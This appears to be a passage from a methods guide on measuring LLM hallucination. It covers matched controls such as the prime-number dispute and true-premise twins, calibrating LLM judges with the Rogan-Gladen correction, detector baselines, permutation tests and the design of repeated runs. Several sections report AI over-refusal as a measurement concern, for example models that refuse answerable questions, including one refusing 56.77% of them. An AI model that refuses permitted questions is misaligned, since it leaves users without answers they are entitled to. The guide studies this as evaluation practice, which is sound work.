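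Fusion might also matter only when the model has to invent something. The fused request for a method could then score 8 and each of the other prompts 3. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as the difference between the two fusion effects, which here is (8 − 3) − (3 − 3) = 5. Such an interaction would support a narrower version of Sato's claim.

Two more versions of the fusion prompt would test whether incompatibility is the problem. One could replace tarot with data on crystal structures, which chemists can sensibly combine with the periodic table to predict how materials behave. The other could replace the periodic table with astrology, which is closely related to tarot. If that version scored as high as the original, the lack of a scientific basis would explain the score better than the distance between the concepts.

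All of this would still cover only one example. Sato suggests trying other pairs, such as law with mythology or physics with literature. Each pair would need its own matched control, since models may speculate more about some subjects than others.

### The prime-number dispute

A test can also lack a control because all its questions have the same correct answer. The best-known case involves models that are now long out of date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of its tests consisted of 500 questions asking whether a number, such as 17077, was prime.

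| Accuracy on 500 primes | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |

The models may have changed how they responded to an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version usually just answered "No".

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero, although neither could tell a prime from any other number. So they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes.

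The composites were a matched control, drawn from the same range as the primes (1,000 to 20,000) and with no factor below 30, so a model couldn't identify them from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime as well, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

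A short calculation shows what the composites do to the scores. Let a be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and b the share of composites that it calls prime. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

[a + (1 − b)] / 2 = 50% + (a − b) / 2.

If a model's answer doesn't depend on the number, a and b are equal and the accuracy is 50%. On that assumption, GPT-4's accuracies of 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June both become 50%.

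Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. This was a much smaller fall than before, but it started well above chance. The choice of composites may explain why Kapoor and Narayanan found no ability to tell primes from composites. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a model can classify them from the last digit alone. If a test includes many of them, a model can score well above 50% without being able to classify harder numbers.

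The long answers from March were not good evidence of calculation either. Kapoor and Narayanan quote one in which GPT-4 listed the possible prime factors of 19997 up to 139 and then stated that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

The coding test in the same study also needed a control. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Removing the marks and running the same programs again would have shown whether the code itself had become worse.

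### True-premise and real-entity twins

A hallucination test with only false-premise questions has the same weakness as a test with only primes. The correct response to "In which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" is that he never did, but a model that disputes every premise would also get this right. The matched true-premise question replaces "Chemistry" with "Physics", and the correct answer becomes 1921.

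Suppose two models each dispute the premise in 90 of 100 false-premise questions. The first also disputes 85 of the 100 matched questions with true premises, a difference of only 5 points, so its response barely depends on whether the premise is true. The second disputes 4 of the matched questions, a difference of 86 points. Without the matched questions, the two models would get the same score, even though the first would be of little use for ordinary questions.

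Twins also help when a researcher is studying the prompt itself. If an emotional prompt raises the error rate by 10 points on both false-premise questions and their twins, it is making the model less accurate in general. A 10-point rise on the false-premise questions alone would suggest that the prompt makes the model more willing to accept false claims.

*UnknownBench* (2024) combines answerable and unanswerable questions in three sets. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) sampled equal numbers of both kinds from each set to test whether models refuse at the right times. One set, with 4,730 questions, includes false premises about how real things are related. Another, with 4,144, includes questions about concepts with invented names. The third, with 4,346, comes closest to changing only one thing, because its unanswerable questions are made by replacing random nouns with concepts that do not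 exist.

Recall measures the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses, and precision measures the share of its refusals that concern unanswerable questions. On a balanced set, a model that refuses everything has 100% recall but only 50% precision. In *Stick to What You Know*, a model trained with Recall Rewrite had substantially higher recall than the others on all three sets. It had also refused most often in the paper's separate tests of factual accuracy, so we can't tell from recall alone whether it had become better at recognising unanswerable questions or simply refused more.

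Refusing too much is a problem in practice. *HalluLens*, another benchmark, also measures how often models refuse questions that have answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers in one of the *HalluLens* factual tasks, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

Some false premises don't prevent a model from answering. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests refusals by editing questions and the texts that go with them. One question asks for the CEO of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary". The text names the CEO, so the expected response is the name, even though the claim about Google is false. Other edits remove information needed to answer, for example by replacing a price with "an undisclosed amount", and the model should then decline. Using both kinds of edit can show whether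 a model refuses because it lacks the answer or because the question contains something odd.

Real-entity twins do the same job for questions about things that don't exist. When Lu and colleagues allowed their models to say "I don't know", hallucination rates on made-up companies and people fell close to zero. Those questions can't show whether the models were recognising unfamiliar names or declining nearly everything. With a twin about a real company, the possible outcomes are easier to interpret:

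| Question about an invented company | Question about a real company | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | Answers correctly | The model separates what it knows from what it doesn't |
| Declines | Declines | It refuses this kind of question, or doesn't know the real company |
| Invents an answer | Answers correctly | It fails to recognise that the company is unfamiliar |
| Invents an answer | Invents an answer | It guesses whenever it lacks the answer |

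The second row is ambiguous because declining is the right response when a model doesn't know a real company. A researcher can resolve this by first asking each question about a real entity under a neutral prompt and keeping only those the model reliably answers correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used this kind of control after training models to refuse. The test included 200 examples of each of two kinds of hallucination and 200 facts the model had recalled correctly. A refusal on one of those facts was a clear sign that the training had gone too far.

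Facts that a model reliably knows tend to be well known, so selecting for them may make the real names look more familiar than the invented ones in every respect. Including some obscure real entities as a separate group helps, especially since Fan and colleagues found that models guess more often about those than about fabricated ones.

### Adding a positive control

If an angry prompt and an otherwise identical calm prompt give the same hallucination rate, researchers need a positive control to show that the experiment could have detected a difference.

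When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess when answering SimpleQA questions, its rate of wrong answers rose by about 56 points. The instruction would be a good positive control because its effect is so large, and it needs only a few extra words, so the model, questions and scorer can stay the same. Holtdirk and colleagues found that mild supportive and sceptical framings made little difference. They could have used a blunt order to agree with the original paper as a positive control. If even that had left the conclusions unchanged, the method probably could not have detected sycophancy.

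Almost any experiment will detect an effect as large as 56 points, however, so detecting it is little evidence that the experiment could detect an effect of 5 points. One solution is to dilute the positive control by adding the instruction to guess to only a random tenth of the questions. The expected rise across the whole set is then about 5.6 points.

If about 15% of answers change between right and wrong, the formula for paired comparisons gives roughly 370 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With 100 questions, the experiment would miss it about two times in three, so finding no difference between the angry and calm prompts would not show that anger has no effect.

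## Checking the scorer on text known to be correct

Even a well-controlled experiment depends on its scorer, and scorers can disagree about whether two models hallucinate at different rates. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five language models judged the same 400 responses, 200 from each of two small models, in a test of a dental hygiene coach. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in one model's responses 17.5 percentage points more often than in the other's. The other four judges found gaps of 1 to 3.5 points, all small enough to be due to chance. No expert had checked the responses, so the flags alone cannot show whether GPT-6.1 Sol caught errors that the others missed or flagged correct responses.

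### False alarms and missed errors

A scorer needs its own controls. The negative control is a set of outputs that someone has verified as correct. The scorer's false-alarm rate is the share of these it flags, and its specificity is the share it passes. The positive control is a set of outputs with known errors, and the scorer's detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of these it flags. Together, the two sets form a calibration set.

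The best negative control is output from the experiment that a person has verified against sources. Encyclopedia articles are easier to find, but a scorer may score them differently from a chatbot's answers. For the positive control, a researcher can take verified outputs and change one fact in each, such as a date or the name of a software package. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so the detection rate will probably look too high unless the control also includes some natural hallucinations that a person has found.

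Small calibration sets give imprecise estimates of a scorer's false-alarm rate. If a scorer flags 5 of 100 correct outputs, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Even if it flags none of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

The scorer also has to use the same definition of "correct" as the experiment. A scoring prompt like Sato's, which covers signs of "hallucination or speculative reasoning", can lead the scorer to penalise an answer that contains no false statement. Scoring the same answer several times won't reveal this, since the scorer can wrongly flag it every time.

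### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A researcher who knows the scorer's false positive and false negative rates can correct the observed hallucination rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The scorer's flags come from two groups of outputs. If h is the true hallucination rate, the scorer flags a share of the hallucinated outputs equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the correct ones equal to 1 − specificity:

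observed rate = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain h gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + h × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for h gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a scorer with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of outputs. The corrected hallucination rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. In 1,000 outputs, about 74 of the 120 flags would be real hallucinations and 46 would be false alarms.

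Only 62% of the flags in this example are right, although the scorer wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. This share of correct flags is the scorer's precision, which many papers report instead of the false-alarm rate. Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. The same scorer would have a precision of 94% if half the outputs were hallucinated, so a precision measured on one set of outputs doesn't carry over to another.

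The correction can also give impossible rates. If this scorer flagged 4% of outputs, the corrected rate would be −1.25%. The scorer would flag about 5% of a perfect model's outputs, so the sensible interpretation is that the true rate is too close to zero for this scorer to measure.

### How calibration widens the interval

The two error rates are themselves estimates, and a confidence interval should allow for that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the uncertainty from the test outputs with the uncertainty from the calibration set. They work with the share of correct answers. Rewritten for hallucinations, their approximate variance is

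[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + h² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate among n outputs, h is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set contains m₀ correct outputs and m₁ hallucinated ones.

In the example, with 1,000 test outputs, the 95% interval would run from 6.2% to 11.3% if the scorer's error rates were known exactly. If those rates were estimated from 100 correct and 100 hallucinated outputs, the interval would run from 3.2% to 14.3%. The full method includes small-sample adjustments that change this range to 1.7% to 13.7%.

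Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because most of the outputs are correct. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the calibration set, which here gives about 162 correct outputs and 38 hallucinated ones. This split reduces the margin from 5.5 points to 4.7 without any more labelling.

Their simulations used a scorer that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. The usual uncorrected 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

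Sometimes it is better to use human labels alone. In the example, having a person label 200 randomly chosen outputs and ignoring the automatic scorer would give a margin of about 3.9 points, smaller than either margin from calibration. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and found that none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

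### A biography as ground truth

Human labels have errors too, since the person checking an answer may not know the facts. Monperrus (2026) avoided most of this problem in *MonperrusBench* by asking models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checking the answers himself. He is a software researcher who is not widely known and has no known namesakes. Of the 33 models in his full ranking, 13 made no factual errors, while Grok 4 made nine and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

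He then listed the false statements he had found and gave the list to five judge models, which had to identify the ones that appeared in each biography. Recall is the same as the detection rate. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flags per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 135 |
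| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99% | 88% | 89 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate judge overall, although its own biography of Monperrus contained four errors. It could do well without knowing the facts because it had the list of known errors. These scores therefore measure how well a judge matches text to errors on the list, and a judge working this way can't find new ones.

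Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the right total, with 93 flags for every 100 real errors. It missed 43 of those errors, but its false alarms offset most of those misses in the total. A study that compared only the judge's total with the human total would have rated it the best of the five. The totals would no longer agree on a set of biographies with few errors, because the judge would have few errors to miss but would still have many correct statements it could wrongly flag.

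A human checker who knows all the facts can still count errors inconsistently. Monperrus reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another, perhaps because it isn't always clear where one false claim ends and the next begins. He also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from precision and recall alone, so his figures can't be used directly in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

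### How a scorer can create a prompt effect

A scorer that has the same error rates under every prompt will distort the measured hallucination rates, but it won't create a difference between prompts whose true rates are equal. The problem is more serious when the scorer's error rates depend on the prompt, because it can then create such a difference.

Suppose a neutral prompt produces short answers and an emotional prompt produces long ones. The true hallucination rate is 10% for both, and the scorer detects 90% of hallucinations in both. But it wrongly flags 2% of correct short answers and 10% of correct long ones.

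| | Neutral prompt, short answers | Emotional prompt, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucinations flagged | 10% × 90% = 9% | 10% × 90% = 9% |
| Correct answers flagged | 90% × 2% = 1.8% | 90% × 10% = 9% |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 18% |

The emotional prompt appears to raise the hallucination rate by 7.2 points. With 500 answers per prompt, the p-value would be about 0.001, and more answers would only make the false result look more certain.

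False-alarm rates like these could easily arise. If a scorer checks each claim separately, wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and marks an answer as hallucinated when any claim is flagged, it will flag about 2% of correct answers with two claims and almost 10% of those with ten.

Calibrating the scorer separately for each prompt fixes this. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with each prompt's own false-alarm rate gives 10% in both cases. Using the short-answer calibration for both would give 10% and 18.2%, a larger false difference between the prompts than with no correction.

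Fiedler (2026) gives a real example of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, though it compares two models, not two prompts, and measures accuracy. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 points more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the calibration from Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points, and Gemma was behind across the whole 95% interval.

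No formula can make this comparison reliable when the scorer is this poor. Separate calibration removed the false certainty but left an interval from about 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was close to zero for Gemma's answers. PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores only to refine the estimates, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points.

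Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring task. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was good enough to reach the correct answer. A correct answer with thin reasoning could therefore fail.

A single accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% accurate on long ones. Checking both forms is good practice, but the judge could still have raised more false alarms on one form and missed more errors on the other.

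Errors can also be concentrated in the control condition. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of impossible coding requests that models should refuse, includes solvable requests as controls. Its judge detected 93% of the human-labelled hallucinations, with a precision of 89%. Most of its disagreements with the human labels were on the solvable controls, where models had used a real software package but invented one of its functions. An average over all the requests would therefore overstate the judge's reliability on the controls.

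### Keeping the scorer blind

Seeing which prompt produced an answer may bias a scorer toward finding errors in the answers expected to be worse. To blind the scorer to the condition, the researcher removes the prompt and any model name, then has the answers from all conditions scored together in random order. If the scorer needs to see the question, the researcher can include the same neutral version of it with every answer.

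Some answers still reveal their condition. For example, a reply to an angry prompt may begin with an apology. Splitting the answers into separate factual claims and scoring each claim removes many of these clues. To check whether the blinding worked, the researcher can ask the scorer to guess each answer's condition. If the two conditions are equally common, a scorer guessing at random is unlikely to get 61 or more out of 100 right.

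Blinding doesn't replace calibration for each condition. In the example of the short and long answers, the length of the text caused the false alarms, so a scorer with no access to the prompts would have made them too.

The people who check the scorer should be blind as well, including to its labels. In *Refusing the Impossible*, people labeled the cases first, without seeing the judge's labels. Every disagreement was then reviewed, but cases in which the person and the judge had made the same mistake were not. This can only have raised the measured agreement. It would be fairer to also report the agreement before the review.

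### Trivial baselines for automatic detectors

Some studies replace the judge with an automatic detector, which uses signals such as the model's uncertainty about its words to estimate how likely a text is to be hallucinated. Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector should also beat a trivial baseline, meaning a rule that ignores the content.

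*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested answer length as a baseline, using three sets of factual questions and two open-weight models. For Mistral-7B, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than four of the five detectors compared. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.721, higher than only one of the five. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length does help predict errors, but a detector that does no better than length has not been shown to detect falsehood itself.

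Length also affected the labels used to test detectors. Many earlier studies labelled an answer as hallucinated if it shared too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. In the data for Mistral, answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold whether or not they were correct, so their false-alarm rate was close to 100%.

These labelling errors made some detectors look better, because the labels and the detectors both responded to length. Random errors would normally have made them look worse. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced the ROUGE labels with judgements from GPT-4o mini, the AUROC of one detector, perplexity, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one set of questions. (The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score.) For Llama, several detectors did slightly better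 with the new labels.

Claims that rest only on ROUGE labels therefore need retesting. GPT-4o mini's labels also contain errors. On 200 answers chosen to include many disagreements between ROUGE and GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o mini had 96% recall but only 74% precision against human labels.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found an even simpler baseline for models that describe images. Here a hallucination is an object that the caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The baseline used the object's position in the caption, counted in tokens, and rated later objects as more likely to be hallucinations. Its AUROC averaged 0.797 across six models. The best of seven published detectors scored 0.813, and five scored below the baseline.

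Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the detectors relied on position by deleting the sentences before an object, which moved it towards the start of the caption. As a matched control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object in roughly the same place. In the model they studied most closely, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the fall in the scores of the two best detectors. Those two also performed almost as well with a blank grey image in place of the real one, although a detector that used the image should have dropped to chance.

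They then asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations now came earlier in the captions, and the same two detectors performed close to chance. A researcher who used either detector to compare this prompt with an ordinary one could have mistaken a change in word order for a change in the hallucination rate.

### Shuffling the labels

Label permutation is another negative control. The researcher randomly reassigns the "hallucinated" and "correct" labels among the outputs and repeats the whole analysis, including any training of the detector. This breaks the link between outputs and labels, so the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays higher, information about the labels is probably leaking into the analysis.

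Repeating the shuffle many times also gives a p-value:

p = (1 + shuffles with a result at least as strong as the real one) / (1 + total shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles equal or exceed the real result, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. To compare two prompts, the researcher swaps the prompts' names at random within each question. For yes-or-no outcomes this is equivalent to McNemar's exact test, but it also works for averages such as the share of false claims per answer.

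In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala used a permutation test to check a score that predicts whether a chatbot will make an error within its next three turns. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.912 with the real labels and averaged 0.518 with shuffled ones (p = 0.006).

The reported average for shuffled labels may be too low. Chance performance on this measure is roughly the share of cases that are positive, and elsewhere in the paper, at least 70% of turns were followed by an error within three turns. If those figures describe the same data, shuffled labels should have averaged 0.70 or more, and the score's advantage over chance would be about half as large as it appears.

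A permutation test can't detect a biased scorer. A detector that responds only to length would pass the test against ROUGE labels, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to length. Pendyala's labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and human reviewers judged 96% of a sample correct. This suggests the labels are reliable overall, but it doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors, and reviewers who see a label before judging it are more likely to agree with it.

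## What repeated runs show and how to divide them

Researchers often send the same prompt to a model many times to show that a hallucination rate is reliable. Repeated runs can only show the kinds of variation that occur between them, so it matters why identical calls give different outputs.

### Why identical calls differ

*Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of variation: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, expert routing and silent model updates. Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, removes deliberate sampling but leaves the other three.

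Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order changes mainly because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, so one user's output can depend on how many other people are using the service. The paper also shows that a common explanation, that the parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the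 same chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

Expert routing can amplify these small differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Schmalbach explains in *How Does Mixture-of-Experts Routing Affect LLM Repeatability?* that the router picks the same experts whenever its inputs are identical. But a tiny rounding difference can make it choose a different expert, which processes the token differently.

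If a provider changes a model without changing its name (a silent update), repeated runs made in one afternoon will usually miss it. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that outputs can also shift over time even when the model version, settings and prompt stay the same. It is therefore safer to spread the calls over different hours and days and to mix the prompts being compared.

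Coqueret and colleagues conclude that outputs generally can't be reproduced exactly through a commercial provider's interface. Running an open-weight model locally gives more control, but the outputs still depend on all the hardware and software used. They recommend treating outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements.

They illustrate the problem by having models classify the sentiment of corporate filings, then examining how variation in the labels affects regressions that use them. For example, suppose share prices rise 5 points more after positive filings than after negative ones, and there are equal numbers of each. If a model mislabels a random 10% of filings, the expected gap between the labelled groups is 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 points. Another run would mislabel different filings and give a slightly different gap. Yu (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model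 Volatility*, similarly found in a case study of share trading that inconsistent sentiment labels for news led to larger variations in the portfolios and their returns.

### What to record

Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and their replication packages (data and code), along with guidance for authors and journals' data editors. Their four sources of variation suggest much of what a useful record would contain. It would include the temperature and any seed to account for sampling, and the model's exact identifier and the time of each call to account for silent updates. For rounding and routing, researchers running a local experiment can record the hardware, software versions and batch size.

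*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) includes a good example of such a record. It covers 200 calls to each of six models, made between 09:05 and 09:08 UTC on 1 September 2026, and lists the requested model, the returned model identifier, the server address and any extra parameters. The calls included no temperature or seed, and the record marks the providers' default settings as unknown.

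Even a careful record has gaps. For one model, both the request and the response gave the model's name as "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a particular version. And 200 calls in three minutes can't show how the answers vary over a day.

### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct outputs, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

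These 1,000 outputs are near copies of one another, even though there are 80 versions. If the date of birth had been wrong, it would have been wrong in all of them, and a study could have counted that one error as 1,000 hallucinations.

After Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the changed software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, a slowdown of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version.

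Small differences at temperature zero can still affect scores. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have given fixed outputs, and accuracy varied by up to 15%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is especially noticeable in reasoning models.

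Repeated runs at temperature zero, however much they vary, are a poor guide to results at other settings or with other wordings. In the earlier example of the painter's date of death, the model was wrong every time at temperature zero but only 70% of the time at temperature 1. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, a change of wording moved accuracy on a single question by 61 points.

A fixed seed lets other researchers reproduce a result, but it has a similar limitation, because only different seeds can show whether the result is robust. A seed is the starting number for the program's random number generator, and the same seed gives the same series of random draws. If the model's token probabilities are also unchanged, the text will be identical. Suppose a model hallucinates on a question 30% of the time, and the chosen seed happens to produce a correct answer. Running that seed 100 times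 gives 100 correct answers, while 100 different seeds would give about 30 hallucinations.

Seeds control only the sampling step, as the blogger zansara points out, so they make no difference at temperature zero. They can be useful when comparing models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* gives each model the same source of randomness, so that random variation in sampling contributes less to the differences between them.

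### The variance of a measured rate

A study with a limited budget has to choose between asking more questions and asking the same questions more often.

Let hᵢ be the probability that a model hallucinates on item i. Suppose a study picks N items at random, generates K answers to each and averages the results. For item i, the fraction of the K answers that are hallucinated has mean hᵢ and, if the runs are independent, variance hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/K. Let W, the within-item variance, be the mean of hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) over all items. Let B, the between-item variance, be the variance of hᵢ over all items, which is large when some items are much harder than others.

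The chance errors are unrelated to how hard the items are, so the two variances add up to B + W/K for a randomly chosen item. Averaging over N independent items divides this by N:

variance of the measured rate = B/N + W/(N × K)

The standard error is the square root of this. If the number of calls is fixed, N × K and the second term stay the same. The first term shrinks as the number of items grows, so asking each item once gives the smallest error. The table shows this for 500 calls, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06.

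| Items | Runs per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 100 | 17.4 points |

Running the 50 items only once would give a standard error of 6.5 points. Running each item ten times reduces the standard error by less than a point, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 5.5 points. Treating the 500 answers as independent observations would wrongly give 2.0 points, a mistake known as pseudoreplication.

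A small pilot with two runs per item is enough to estimate B and W. Two runs of item i disagree with probability 2hᵢ(1 − hᵢ), so W is half the share of items whose two runs disagree. For yes-or-no outcomes, B + W equals m(1 − m), where m is the overall hallucination rate. If the rate is 30% and the runs disagree on 12% of items, W is 0.06 and B is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15, as in the table.

The best division changes if new items are expensive. Suppose writing a question and finding its correct answer costs c times as much as generating and scoring one response. The most efficient number of runs per item is then about √(c × W/B). With the same variances and c = 40, that is four runs.

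More items also help less when a study compares two prompts on the same questions, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. B is then the variance of the prompt's effect across items, and W is the sum of the two prompts' within-item variances. If the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across items and each prompt's within-item variance is 0.06, running 50 items ten times per prompt gives a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for running 500 items once per prompt.

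*Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) collected 20 responses to each social media message and repeatedly simulated a majority vote among three of them. It doesn't report standard errors, because more simulations could make them arbitrarily small without reflecting the real uncertainty. A standard error based on the differences between messages would have avoided this problem, since running more simulations wouldn't shrink it towards zero.

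### When repeats are worth the cost

Estimating the hallucination rate on a particular item still requires repeated runs. If a model hallucinates on an item 30% of the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is 14 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with 100.

Repeated runs are also necessary for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability h in each run, the probability of seeing it at least once in K independent runs is 1 − (1 − h)ᴷ. For a failure that occurs 1% of the time, this is about 10% with ten runs and 63% with 100. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 runs.

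A third reason to repeat runs is to measure stability. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran its hallucination checkers three times on the same answers. An audit confirmed 59 hallucinations. In a typical run, the simplest checker found 21 of them, or 36%, but its three runs together found 42. It caught 26 in only one run, 11 in two runs and 5 in all three. If every hallucination had an independent 36% chance of being caught in each run, the expected numbers would be about 26, 14 and 3. The checker was therefore missing hallucinations almost at random, which couldn't have been detected from a single run.

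Combining runs also combines their false alarms, so three runs are not necessarily better than one. The audit covered only flagged questions, so the true detection rates may be lower.

How a study combines repeated runs changes what it measures. *Place Matters* (2025) put each legal query to each model ten times at temperature zero and scored only the most frequent answer. This makes the result less dependent on chance, but the resulting hallucination rate isn't the one users would experience. If a model gives the same correct answer six times and a false one four times, this method records no hallucination, although 40% of users would receive a false answer.

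The study also matched answers word for word. If seven correct answers were each worded slightly differently and three false ones were identical, the study would score the false answer. Scoring all ten answers and averaging the results would avoid both problems.

### One hundred runs of the same task

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five prompting methods intended to reduce hallucinations in industrial work. They ran each method 100 times on one fixed task, using a version of GPT-5 at temperature 0.7. The same model, at temperature zero, judged each response as better than, the same as or worse than a baseline response. The verdict covered accuracy, clarity and directness, so a "better" response doesn't necessarily contain fewer hallucinations.

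Freeman and colleagues then revised four of the methods and ran all five ten more times.

| Method | Task | Better / same / worse in 100 runs | In the ten-run check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until two answers agree | Software project plan | 75 / 18 / 7 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Extract the facts, then write | Same project plan | 34 / 25 / 41 | 8 / 1 / 1 |
| Four specialised agents | Business software outage | 80 / 19 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
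| Add equipment data (not revised) | Air-conditioning fault | 100 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Add a glossary | Ventilation fault with 17 acronyms | 77 / 22 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |

The 100 out of 100 result is good evidence that this judge would nearly always prefer the answers produced with equipment data on this fault, but little evidence about other faults. With only one task, N is 1, so repeated runs can neither estimate nor reduce the between-item variance. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the judge may have favoured longer answers. A person who reviewed 20 of the runs agreed that the diagnoses had improved, but found the judge somewhat more lenient about wordiness than a human engineer might be.

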